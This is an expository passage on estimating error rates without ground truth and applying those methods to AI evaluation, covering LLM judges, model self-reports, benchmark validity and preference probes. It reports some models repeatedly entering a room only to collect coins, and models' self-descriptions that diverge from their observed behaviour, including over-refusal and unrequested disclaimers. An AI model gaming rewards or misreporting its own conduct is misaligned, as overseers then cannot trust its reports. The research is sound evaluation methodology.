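They illustrate the use of three measures with three radiologists who independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Treating the majority opinion as the truth instead gave miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. Majority voting understates the misses because a case that two of the three radiologists overlook is no longer counted as a case.

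These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the condition. They also assume that the radiologists make errors independently. Walter and Irwig point out that the second radiologist may look worst only because the other two tend to make the same mistakes. The data provide seven free numbers, all needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so they can't be used to test this assumption. With a fourth measure, there are six more free numbers than unknowns, which makes it possible to test whether the model fits.

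#### Dawid and Skene's method

With three or more measures, the equations generally have no simple algebraic solution. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, describe an iterative method that they call "slow but sure". For yes/no ratings of AI tasks, it would work like this:

1. Guess whether each task is within reach, for example by taking a majority vote of the raters.
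2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the true share and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those numbers to calculate the probability that each task is within reach.
4. Return to the second step, counting a task with a probability of 0.8 as eight tenths of a task within reach, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The third step gives more weight to accurate raters. Suppose half the tasks are within reach, and two raters who are each 60% accurate say yes to a task while a third who is 95% accurate says no. The odds that the task is within reach are (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12 to 1, which is a probability of 11%, even though a majority vote would classify the task as within reach.

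The method can also handle ratings with more than two categories, and different raters can have different error rates. Dawid and Skene applied it to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. But it estimates each rater's accuracy only from the pattern of agreement, so raters who share a mistake will look accurate, and a rater who disagrees with them will look inaccurate.

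#### Continuous scores

Three measures are also enough for scores on a continuous scale, such as estimates of how long tasks take. Suppose that each score follows the simple error model given earlier, and that the errors are independent. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their correlations with the truth. Three measures give three such products, which lead to

true share of measure 1's variance = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

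where r₁₂ is the correlation between measures 1 and 2, and so on. The true share is the part of a measure's variance that comes from the true value and not from error. If the three correlations are r₁₂ = 0.60, r₁₃ = 0.48 and r₂₃ = 0.40, the true share for measure 1 is 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.40 = 0.72. Rearranging the formula gives 0.50 for measure 2 and 0.32 for measure 3.

If measures 1 and 2 share some error, their correlation will be too high. Raising it to 0.70 would increase their estimated true shares to 0.84 and 0.58 and lower the third measure's to 0.27, even though the third measure hasn't changed. Sometimes the result is impossible, which reveals the problem. With r₁₂ = 0.90, for example, measure 1 would have an estimated true share of 1.08, and a share can't exceed 1.

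The formula uses only correlations, so it can't detect a constant bias or a wrong slope. Also, "truth" here means whatever the three measures have in common, which could be the length of a task's instructions rather than how long the work takes.

### When error rates differ between easy and hard tasks

Hui and Walter's method needs two groups with different true shares, such as easy and hard tasks, but difficulty may also affect the error rates. In the example above, suppose the self-report's specificity is really 0.50 for hard tasks and 0.60 for easy ones, with everything else unchanged. If we assume that specificity is the same in both groups, the equations give the following values.

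| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share within reach, easy group | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Share within reach, hard group | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Self-report sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Self-report specificity | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Test sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Test specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The estimated specificity of the self-report is lower than its true value in either group, and the test looks better than it is. We couldn't detect these errors from the output, because the estimates reproduce both tables exactly. If the specificity in the hard group were 0.40, the test's sensitivity would be estimated at 105%, and we would know that an assumption had failed.

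Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012), in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, report that *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, a 2005 article on these assumptions, advises choosing groups that don't change the error rates. Splitting coding tasks by subject might be safer than splitting them by length, if the true shares still differ between the groups. Pereira and colleagues also let sensitivity and specificity depend on recorded characteristics, such as a patient's age. For AI tasks, these might be length or programming language. This only helps if the recorded characteristics explain the differences in error rates. Zhang and Martinez had models rate each item's difficulty and found that the ratings accounted for at most 35% of the excess variation in the models' errors.

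Another option is to use more than two groups. A third group adds three numbers and only one unknown, so the spare numbers can be used to check whether error rates differ between groups. In *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019) grouped 1,473 cattle by district, across 13 districts, and also analysed the two study sites separately. The estimates for the two sites were similar, though the sensitivities were too uncertain to rule out a real difference.

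The same issue arises when a language model judges other models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single judge with unknown error rates can still rank models correctly on a yes/no score, provided it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 would accept 55% of answers from a model that is right 30% of the time, and 65% from one that is right half the time. This overstates both models' accuracy but ranks them correctly. If the judge were more lenient towards the weaker model, with a specificity of 0.40, it would accept 69% of that model's answers and reverse the order.

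Vossler and colleagues prove that when a judge uses three or more score levels, even constant error rates don't guarantee that the ranking can be recovered, however many answers the judge scores. They therefore recommend varying the assumptions about the judge and checking whether the ranking changes. In their experiments, the rankings held up on some benchmarks, including the difficult science questions in GPQA, but not on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH.

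### When errors are dependent

Independence can fail even if two measures work in different ways, because some cases are harder for every measure. In medicine, a mild infection is harder to detect than a severe one, so several tests may all miss the same mild case. Similarly, the tasks within a model's reach range from those it completes every time to those it completes 55% of the time. A cautious model may well answer no when asked whether it can do one of these less reliable tasks. It is also most likely to fail a single attempt at them, so both measures can miss the same ability.

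Dependence that looks minor can still have a large effect on the estimates. In the worked example, if the errors were independent, both measures would return a yes on 2% of the tasks that are out of reach. Suppose they really do so on 4%, with the same sensitivities and specificities as before. Hui and Walter's equations then estimate that the test wrongly passes 1% of the out-of-reach tasks (a specificity of 0.99), when it really passes 5% (a specificity of 0.95). Adding groups would not expose this error, because with only two measures, some version of the model with independent errors always fits equally well.

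Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulations to measure how much falsely assuming that tests' errors are independent distorts the estimates. Each simulated dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests. Four tests resembled blood tests and the fifth a bacterial culture. In one scenario, the same infected people were harder for all four blood tests to detect, while the culture's errors were independent. Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for this scenario and analysed them in several ways.

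| Assumption in the analysis | 95% intervals containing the culture's true specificity | 95% intervals containing a blood test's true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is perfect | 0% | 89% |
| All errors are independent | 8% | 80% |
| Blood tests' errors are dependent among the infected | 97% | 96% |

When the analysis assumed independence, it underestimated the specificity of the culture, the only test whose errors were independent. All four blood tests probably missed some of the same infected people, so the model classified those people as healthy and counted their positive cultures as false positives. An evaluation that compares four similar AI judges with one direct test could go wrong in the same way.

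Treating the culture as perfect was still worse overall. It produced specificity estimates for the blood tests that were 10 to 20% too low, and none of their intervals contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming imperfect tests are independent, even when they aren't, is much better than treating one of them as perfect.

With enough measures, researchers can detect signs of dependence between their errors. Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed results from 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, the disease for which Lim and colleagues estimated that culture detects about 62% of cases. All five tests were positive in 69 patients. The model with independent errors predicted 49 such patients, while one that allowed errors to be dependent in both infected and uninfected people predicted 65. That second model estimated culture's sensitivity at 67%, and another that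 allowed dependence only in uninfected people estimated it at 74%. Both intervals were wide, so the correction for an imperfect gold standard is also uncertain.

Asking the same AI judge repeatedly produces especially strong dependence. Zhang and Martinez collected ten ratings of each item from every model, which made 52,500 ratings in all. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, then n ratings are worth

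n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. On the easier set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than two.

Under a model that assumes independence, ten identical answers are strong evidence that the judge rarely makes mistakes. Zhang and Martinez found that the model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates in all 42 settings, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value based on human labels. More ratings from the same judge would not have corrected these estimates.

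### Dependence terms and prior information

The obvious remedy is to include dependence in the model. De Bronsvoort and colleagues do so by adding a term to the share of true cases that both tests detect:

share detected by both = sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2 + c

A second term does the same for false positives. The tests' accuracy limits how large these terms can be. With sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the two tests can't jointly detect more than 85% of cases, so c can't exceed 0.085. Keddie and colleagues instead give each person a hidden score that raises or lowers the sensitivity of several tests at once. In their simulations, allowing for dependence among the infected reduced precision by less than 2% when the tests were actually independent, so they recommend including it even if researchers are unsure whether it exists. Their most general model failed to produce a reliable fit in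 3 to 13% of simulations.

Zhang and Martinez add a single parameter for the correlation between repeated ratings. On the easier questions, the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers then contained the human-labelled value in 19 of 21 settings, up from none, but they were about twelve times as wide. Estimating the correlation generally requires at least five ratings per item, and very strong correlations remain a problem. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 and error rates that added up to 0.25, the new model still underestimated the sum by 0.10 with ten ratings per item.

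With two measures and dependence terms for both true and false cases, adding more groups cannot determine the measures' error rates. Every group's table is a mixture of the same two sets of frequencies, one for true cases and one for false cases, and many different pairs of sets could produce the same tables. Identifying the right pair requires information from another source.

One source of information is a prior, a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before the analysis. De Bronsvoort and colleagues used published results to choose a prior with a mean of 95% for the sensitivity of a commercial blood test. They combined it with their data and estimated the sensitivity at 85%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 99%. They attribute the wide interval to the small number of infected cattle, but the dependence terms probably also contribute.

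Sometimes prior knowledge is strong enough to fix one of a test's error rates in advance. Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, compared four tests for a tapeworm in 300 foxes. The reference test involves finding the worms in a dead fox's intestine. The worms are distinctive enough that false positives are very rare, so the researchers set the test's specificity to 100%. They estimated its sensitivity at 88.5%, although earlier work had suggested 98%. A similar approach might suit a proof checker in AI evaluation, because the checker almost never accepts an invalid proof but may reject a valid one that is badly formatted.

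A prior can also determine the estimate when the data contain little information. Otero-Abad and colleagues checked for this by changing one prior at a time, from favouring a high sensitivity or specificity to favouring a low one. If an estimate changes with its prior, it mostly reflects what the researchers already believed.

### A small set of carefully checked labels

Finding out the truth for a few tasks is often more convincing. Experts could check a random sample closely enough that their remaining errors are negligible, and researchers could then use these labels to correct a lower-effort measure that covers all the tasks.

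One approach uses the checked tasks to estimate the cheap measure's sensitivity and specificity. The formula for the yes rate can then be turned around:

true share = (yes rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a model's self-reports are positive for 55% of the tasks, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, the true share of tasks it can do is 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error in the 55% figure, and the result can be negative, as Walter and Irwig note. Using the wrong error rates is a greater danger. If the true specificity were 0.50, the self-reports would be positive for 62% of the tasks, and the formula, still using 0.60, would give 44% instead of 30%. This is a particular risk when the error rates come from an older model.

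Another approach, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate error rates. It subtracts the average error on the checked tasks from the average on all tasks. Suppose that, by the model's own ratings, it can do 55% of 10,000 tasks, and experts check a random 200. If the ratings give 56% for those 200 but the experts find that the model can do only 31%, the ratings are too high by 25 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30%. This works whatever causes the errors, because the checked tasks are a random sample of all the tasks. It would not work if the experts had checked only the tasks that looked suspicious.

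Indirect labels may add less precision than expected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of estimators that combine direct and indirect labels. In this example, they imply that an unlimited number of self-reports would make the 200 checked tasks as informative as about 254 such tasks alone. Using the test instead, with its sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.95, would make them as informative as about 576. If the indirect measure is poor, most of the precision has to come from the expert labels.

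Shen and colleagues try to make better use of a small checked set by bounding a judge's error rates. They use the checked labels to calculate a 75% interval for each rate, then find the failure rate that best fits all the labels while keeping the judge's error rates within those intervals. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods, about the same improvement as adding roughly 10% more checked labels. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and analysing each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few checked labels.

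Setting bounds on an error rate is risky, because an interval that excludes the true rate introduces a bias that more labels from the judge won't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the judge's false alarm rate matters most. If 5% of answers are failures, a small mistake in that rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the share of failures that the judge detects. An evaluation of a fairly safe model should therefore check many acceptable answers as well as the ones that look harmful.

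Zhang and Martinez also tested how much checked labels help. Without any labels, their estimates of the share of correct answers were off by an average of 12 percentage points in the settings where the judge did better than chance. Labelling 10% of the items reduced this to about 3 points. In the seven settings where the judge did no better than chance, the error fell from 27 points to 4, since the labels show which way the judge is biased. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the labelled items were chosen to contain nearly the same proportion of correct answers as the whole set, so that proportion alone was almost enough to estimate the share accurately. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge this, and report a similar pattern in simulations with randomly chosen labels.

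The labels did not help identify which individual answers were correct, and sometimes made identification less accurate. If a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate, its verdict on an unchecked answer gives little information about whether that answer is correct, and labels on other answers can't supply what is missing. A small checked set can therefore correct an estimate of how many tasks a model can do without showing which ones.

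## When agreement is evidence, and when it is not

Without checked labels, the usual evidence for a measure is that it agrees with another one. If a model's self-report and a test both indicate that it can do a task, most people will trust both results more than either alone. Whether that added trust is justified depends on how likely the two measures were to agree by mistake.

### The argument from agreement

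The reasoning has three premises.

1. Two measures agree.
2. Their errors have separate causes.
3. Measures whose errors have separate causes would be unlikely to agree this well unless both tracked the target quantity.

If two measures agree, and they would be unlikely to agree unless both tracked the target quantity, then both probably track it. The agreement is easy to check, but people often accept the second premise only because the two measures look different.

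The second premise matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can do a given task, and two yes/no measures are each 80% accurate whether or not it can. A yes from one measure raises the probability that the model can do the task to 80%. If the errors are independent, both measures return a yes on 64% of the tasks the model can do and on 4% of the tasks it can't, so two yeses raise the probability to 64/68, or 94%. If the second measure copies the first, its yes adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. The table also includes a second measure that copies the first on a random half of the tasks.

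| Second measure | How often the two agree | Probability after two yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 94% |
| Copies the first half the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 80% |

The measures that agree most often provide the weakest evidence when they agree. Two independent measures that are each 80% accurate would agree 68% of the time, so a rate well above that is a sign of shared error, meaning errors with a common cause. Adding more measures doesn't solve this. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, five yeses from independent measures would raise the probability of yes to 99.9%, but five from measures that always give the same answer would raise it only to 80%, the same as one yes.

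Two yeses can be weaker evidence than one. Suppose the two measures never wrongly reject the same task but always wrongly accept the same ones. Both then return yes on 60% of the tasks within reach and 20% of the others, and the probability after two yeses is only 75%. Something like this could happen with a model's self-report and an automatic grader if some task descriptions leave out the hardest requirement. The model would say yes because the task looks easy, and the grader would pass a bad solution because it doesn't check that requirement.

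In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish between lines of evidence that depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and lines of evidence that are probabilistically independent. Stegenga and Menon argue that the first kind of independence is not enough to justify an argument from agreement. The self-report and the grader are independent in the first sense, since they work in completely different ways, but their errors still coincide.

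The third premise can fail even when the errors are independent. Two measures that each return "yes" on a random 95% of tasks will agree about 90% of the time, although neither contains any information about the tasks. Chance agreement is less likely when there are more possible answers. Two people who guess at random among ten equally likely difficulty levels will match only 10% of the time.

### Robustness and the thermometer

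Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods all reach it. He took the term from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, people can see and feel the edge of a table in the same place, and few illusions would fool both senses in the same way.

This account suits situations with no ground truth, because it doesn't require any measure to be perfect. Wimsatt quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote that "we have only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests." Campbell advised measuring each property in at least two ways that differ as much as possible in the irrelevant factors that affect them.

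In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists developed thermometers without a standard to check them against. A mercury thermometer infers temperature from the expansion of mercury. To check that mercury expands evenly, you need to know the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that already works. Thermometers with different fluids disagreed between the fixed points, and nobody could tell directly which was right.

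In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault partly avoided the problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, although he had no true temperature scale to compare them with.

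Thermometers that agree can still share a fault. If air expanded unevenly in the same way at every density, all of Regnault's air thermometers would be wrong and would still agree. But his test didn't have to prove the readings correct to be useful. It could detect errors that came from the glass or the density, and it did detect them in mercury thermometers. Agreement seems to be evidence only against errors whose causes differ between the measures, so researchers need some idea of what might cause errors before they can choose what to vary.

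One way to check an AI evaluation is to vary the prompt wording, as Tamkin and McCrory did with Claude's time estimates. This check can't reveal an error that every wording produces, just as comparing air thermometers can't reveal an error they all share.

Wimsatt's example of false robustness comes from evolutionary biology. In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Different biologists, some of them sympathetic to group selection, had built the models with different simplifications, yet almost all the models predicted that it would rarely matter. But when Wade ran experiments on flour beetles, group selection was often strong enough to overwhelm selection among individuals.

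Wade then identified five unrealistic assumptions common in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of the five, so any two models shared at least one of them. Wimsatt attributes this to the biologists' shared habits of simplification. A panel of AI judges from different companies could have the same problem if the companies trained them on similar text with similar methods.

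### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to look for shared error. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose they want to measure coding ability and caution (declining harmful requests) across many models. They ask each model to rate itself on both properties, then give it coding tasks and harmful requests and score what it does. The results below are invented, and each measure's reliability is in brackets.

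| | Coding, self-report | Caution, self-report | Coding, test | Caution, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, self-report | (0.95) | | | |
| Caution, self-report | 0.70 | (0.93) | | |
| Coding, test | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Caution, test | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

Convergent validity requires different methods of measuring the same property to correlate strongly. Here the correlations are 0.35 for coding and 0.30 for caution. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be higher than those between measures of different properties, even measures that use the same method. The self-reports of coding and caution fail this requirement because they correlate at 0.70.

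Much of the variation in the self-reports probably comes from a general tendency to give favourable answers. Models that rate themselves highly on coding also tend to rate themselves highly on caution, although their test scores on the two properties are nearly unrelated. A researcher who had measured only coding would miss this pattern and might take the 0.35 correlation as modest support for the self-reports. The self-reports may still contain some information specific to each property, since 0.35 and 0.30 are higher than the correlations of 0.20 and 0.15 between different properties measured by different methods.

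The matrix is only useful if the methods really differ. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires about the same five personality traits, one with 300 items and the other with 44. They asked each model to answer as 50 people, based on short descriptions of their lives, and varied the instructions to get 1,250 sets of answers per model. For GPT-4o, matching traits on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. This was 0.48 higher than the average correlation between traits that didn't match, so the answers met both of Campbell and Fiske's requirements.

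But both methods were questionnaires on which the model rated statements about itself. The results are good evidence that GPT-4o can answer consistently as a given character across two questionnaires. They are much weaker evidence about how it behaves in other situations, because anything that affects its answers to questionnaires in general would affect both. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this separately for some models and found that prompts describing a personality also changed the social media posts the models wrote.

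### What 56 benchmarks have in common

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from typical ones and four with formatting problems. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

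Safety benchmarks often failed the test of convergent validity. Pairs meant to measure the same thing, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, frequently had correlations near or below zero. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the score on another. The benchmarks may still be good, because words like "bias" cover many things and a model might have one kind of bias without another.

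Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmark scores as with each other. Someone who compared only two reasoning benchmarks would find good agreement and might conclude that both measure reasoning, when both could be measuring general ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, so their results can't show whether the benchmarks also measure something more specific.

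The way a benchmark scores answers also mattered. Desai and colleagues fitted a regression to pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, predicting each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a subject and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, twice the 0.138 for sharing a subject. When the researchers only distinguished benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the subject coefficient fell to about zero.

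So two benchmarks can agree partly because both rely on AI judges. The size of this effect is uncertain because existing benchmarks don't cover every combination of subject and format. Campbell and Fiske's design measures every property by every method, which makes it much easier to separate the influence of the property from that of the method.

Comparisons among bias benchmarks gave a similar result without relying on the regression. If benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct properties, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, which means the scores depended more on how a benchmark tested for bias than on whether it tested for gender or racial bias.

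They also tested whether some benchmarks were mislabeled. One benchmark they tested was BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. A typical item describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The same kind of test supported the existing label of OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals, so the method doesn't reject every label it checks.

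### Self-reports, human raters and AI judges

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares what models say about their habits with how they behave. Earlier studies had found little connection between the two, but they used personality questionnaires written for people. If those questions suited language models poorly, the studies would be weak evidence about whether models can describe themselves. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests.

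Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that rise and fall together, gave five scales based on 100 of the items: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests), boldness (giving original and confident opinions) and verbosity (adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help). The scales were very reliable by the usual standards. Models' scores barely changed between runs, and the same five groups of items appeared in both halves of the data.

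To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from every model, or 2,500 in total. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the responses on the five scales, but no judge rated responses from its own company's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses. Contreras also measured features of the text, such as word count. The correlations across the 25 models were as follows.

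| Scale | Self-report with humans | Self-report with judges | Humans with judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Humans and judges agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a low figure. Given the reliability of both measures, the highest expected correlations range from 0.55 for the scales with the noisiest human ratings to 0.78 for guardedness, where the human ratings were most reliable. Yet self-reported guardedness had a slightly negative correlation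 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest achievable value, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true correlation could be zero. The text counts gave only limited support. Models that reported more verbosity offered further help somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.35), but their responses were hardly any longer (0.12). Word count was a reasonable check, since it correlated with human ratings of verbosity at 0.44. It correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.87, which suggests the judges relied on length much more than people did.

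#### An impossible result for responsiveness

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had only the AI judges would probably have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The correlation of 0.59 between the human and AI judges' ratings would also have made the AI judges look trustworthy.

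The three-measure formula from the previous section shows that something is wrong. If the three measures had independent errors, the share of the variance in the judges' ratings that comes from true differences between models would be

0.53 × 0.59 / 0.18 = 1.74

or 174%, which is impossible. Random error in the human ratings alone wouldn't produce this result, because on average it lowers both of their correlations by the same proportion and cancels out. One explanation is that self-reports and judges' ratings share an error that human ratings don't, which would make the 0.53 too high.

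This shared error wouldn't come from judges preferring their own company's models, because Contreras excluded those ratings. It also doesn't seem to come from obvious features of style, since the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings was still 0.67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Perhaps the judges and the tested models have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant is like, and use them both to rate others and to describe themselves. Contreras suggests that training gives models a consistent way of presenting themselves as helpful, but the study didn't test where the shared component comes from.

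With only 25 models, the impossible result could also be due to chance. The interval for the correlation between self-reports and human ratings runs from −0.21 to 0.46. If the true value were 0.40 and the other two correlations were as observed, the formula would give 78%, which is possible. Contreras also tests whether a single common factor could explain all three correlations. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least about 0.32. The observed value is 0.14 lower, but the interval for this difference includes zero. In a separate test, self-reports were significantly closer to the judges' ratings than to the human ones (p = 0.04), though this was one uncorrected test on one of five scales.

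The human ratings are also an imperfect reference. People often disagreed about individual responses, and each model's average typically came from only 37 ratings. The available text counts can't show which group was right about responsiveness, because they barely correlated with either group's ratings. The judges may have detected something real that the people missed. Still, the broader finding doesn't depend on responsiveness. Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the judges' ratings, so they would be a poor guide to the models' habits even if the judges were the better reference.

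The results may depend on the form of the questions. Contreras included 60 scenarios, each with four responses for the model to choose from. Models' scores on these scenarios had an average correlation of −0.07 with their scores on direct statements about the same type of behaviour. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two kinds of self-report lacked convergent validity even with each other. It is therefore too early to conclude that no form of self-report can predict a model's behaviour, but high reliability on one questionnaire is clearly not enough to show that it does.

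### Stated preferences and choices

Some properties have no ground truth that researchers can check, even in a few cases. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, are interested in the welfare of language models, if models have any. They assume that satisfying a being's preferences is at least correlated with its welfare, and ask whether a model's preferences can be measured. They compare what a model says it would like to talk about with what it chooses when it has alternatives. They argue that if several independent measures agree under many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that all of them measure the same thing.

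The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first gave each model three open-ended prompts, 100 times each, and identified the topics it mentioned most. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity.

Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's own stated interests. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In the first condition, the model could read whatever it liked. In the second, it had to pay coins to enter a room, and the preferred room cost ten times as much as the one with criticism. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room, and it earned ten times as much for the room with criticism as for the preferred one. Each model had ten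 sessions in each condition.

When the models could choose freely, letters about their stated interests made up 55% of what Sonnet 4 read, 42% of what Opus 4 read and 26% of what Sonnet 3.7 read. Choosing at random would have given 25%. Stated preferences and choices therefore agreed for two of the three models.

The agreement weakened when rooms cost or paid coins. When the preferred room was the most expensive, its share fell to 36% for Opus 4 and 28% for Sonnet 4. When it paid the least, the shares were 33% and 25%. Some models repeatedly entered the room with criticism to collect coins without reading anything. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of around 25% still indicates a strong preference when the price is ten times higher. That claim is hard to judge because they never told the models what the coins were for, and a model that attached no value to coins would have no reason to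 avoid the expensive room.

Even the agreement under free choice might only reflect a general preference for open-ended conversation, because the alternatives to the preferred letters were coding problems, repetitive tasks and insults. A model with that preference would choose the preferred room whatever its letters were about. A test of discriminant validity would also offer each model the letters written for another model. If stated preferences are specific, Opus 4 should choose letters about its own interests over equally thoughtful letters about Sonnet 3.7's.

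A deeper problem is that both measures come from the same trained model. Training could make a model write about consciousness when a prompt is open-ended and also choose letters about it. Whether this counts as shared error depends on what the researchers want to measure. If a preference is just a stable tendency to choose some topics over others, a tendency that comes from training is a preference, and the agreement is good evidence of it. If the target is welfare, the same agreement might appear in a model that has none. Tagliabue and Dung recognise this problem. They interpret their results on the assumption that the models are capable of welfare, and remain uncertain whether they measured it.

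In a second experiment, they gave these three models and one based on Llama 3.1 a 42-item questionnaire designed to measure psychological wellbeing in people. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not have affected the answers. Asking for the reply in a code block raised Opus 4's average from 178 to 204, although its scores typically varied by only about 5 points between runs with the same prompt. Putting an unrelated fictional dialogue before each item raised Sonnet 3.7's average from 210 to 253. Within each condition, each model's answers were almost always consistent with one another, even though every item was in a separate conversation.

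Repeating the questionnaire with the same prompt would have made it look like a precise measure of wellbeing. The problem appeared only when the researchers changed something about the prompt that should have been irrelevant. Regnault's mercury thermometers failed in a similar way when he changed the glass.

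## How to find the cause of a disagreement

When a model claims that it can do most of a set of tasks and then fails half of them in a test, it may have overestimated its ability. The test may also have rejected correct work, or the model's claim may be about something other than what the test measures. These explanations produce different patterns in the data, and a few follow-up tests will usually distinguish them.

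| Cause | Trace in the data | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The measures have different targets | The gap survives any number of repeats | Rescore one measure so that both have the same target |
| Random error | The gap changes size, or reverses, between repeats | Repeat both measures |
| The indirect measure is biased | The gap survives repeats, and hand checks confirm the test results | Ask again in other words, and check a random sample by hand |
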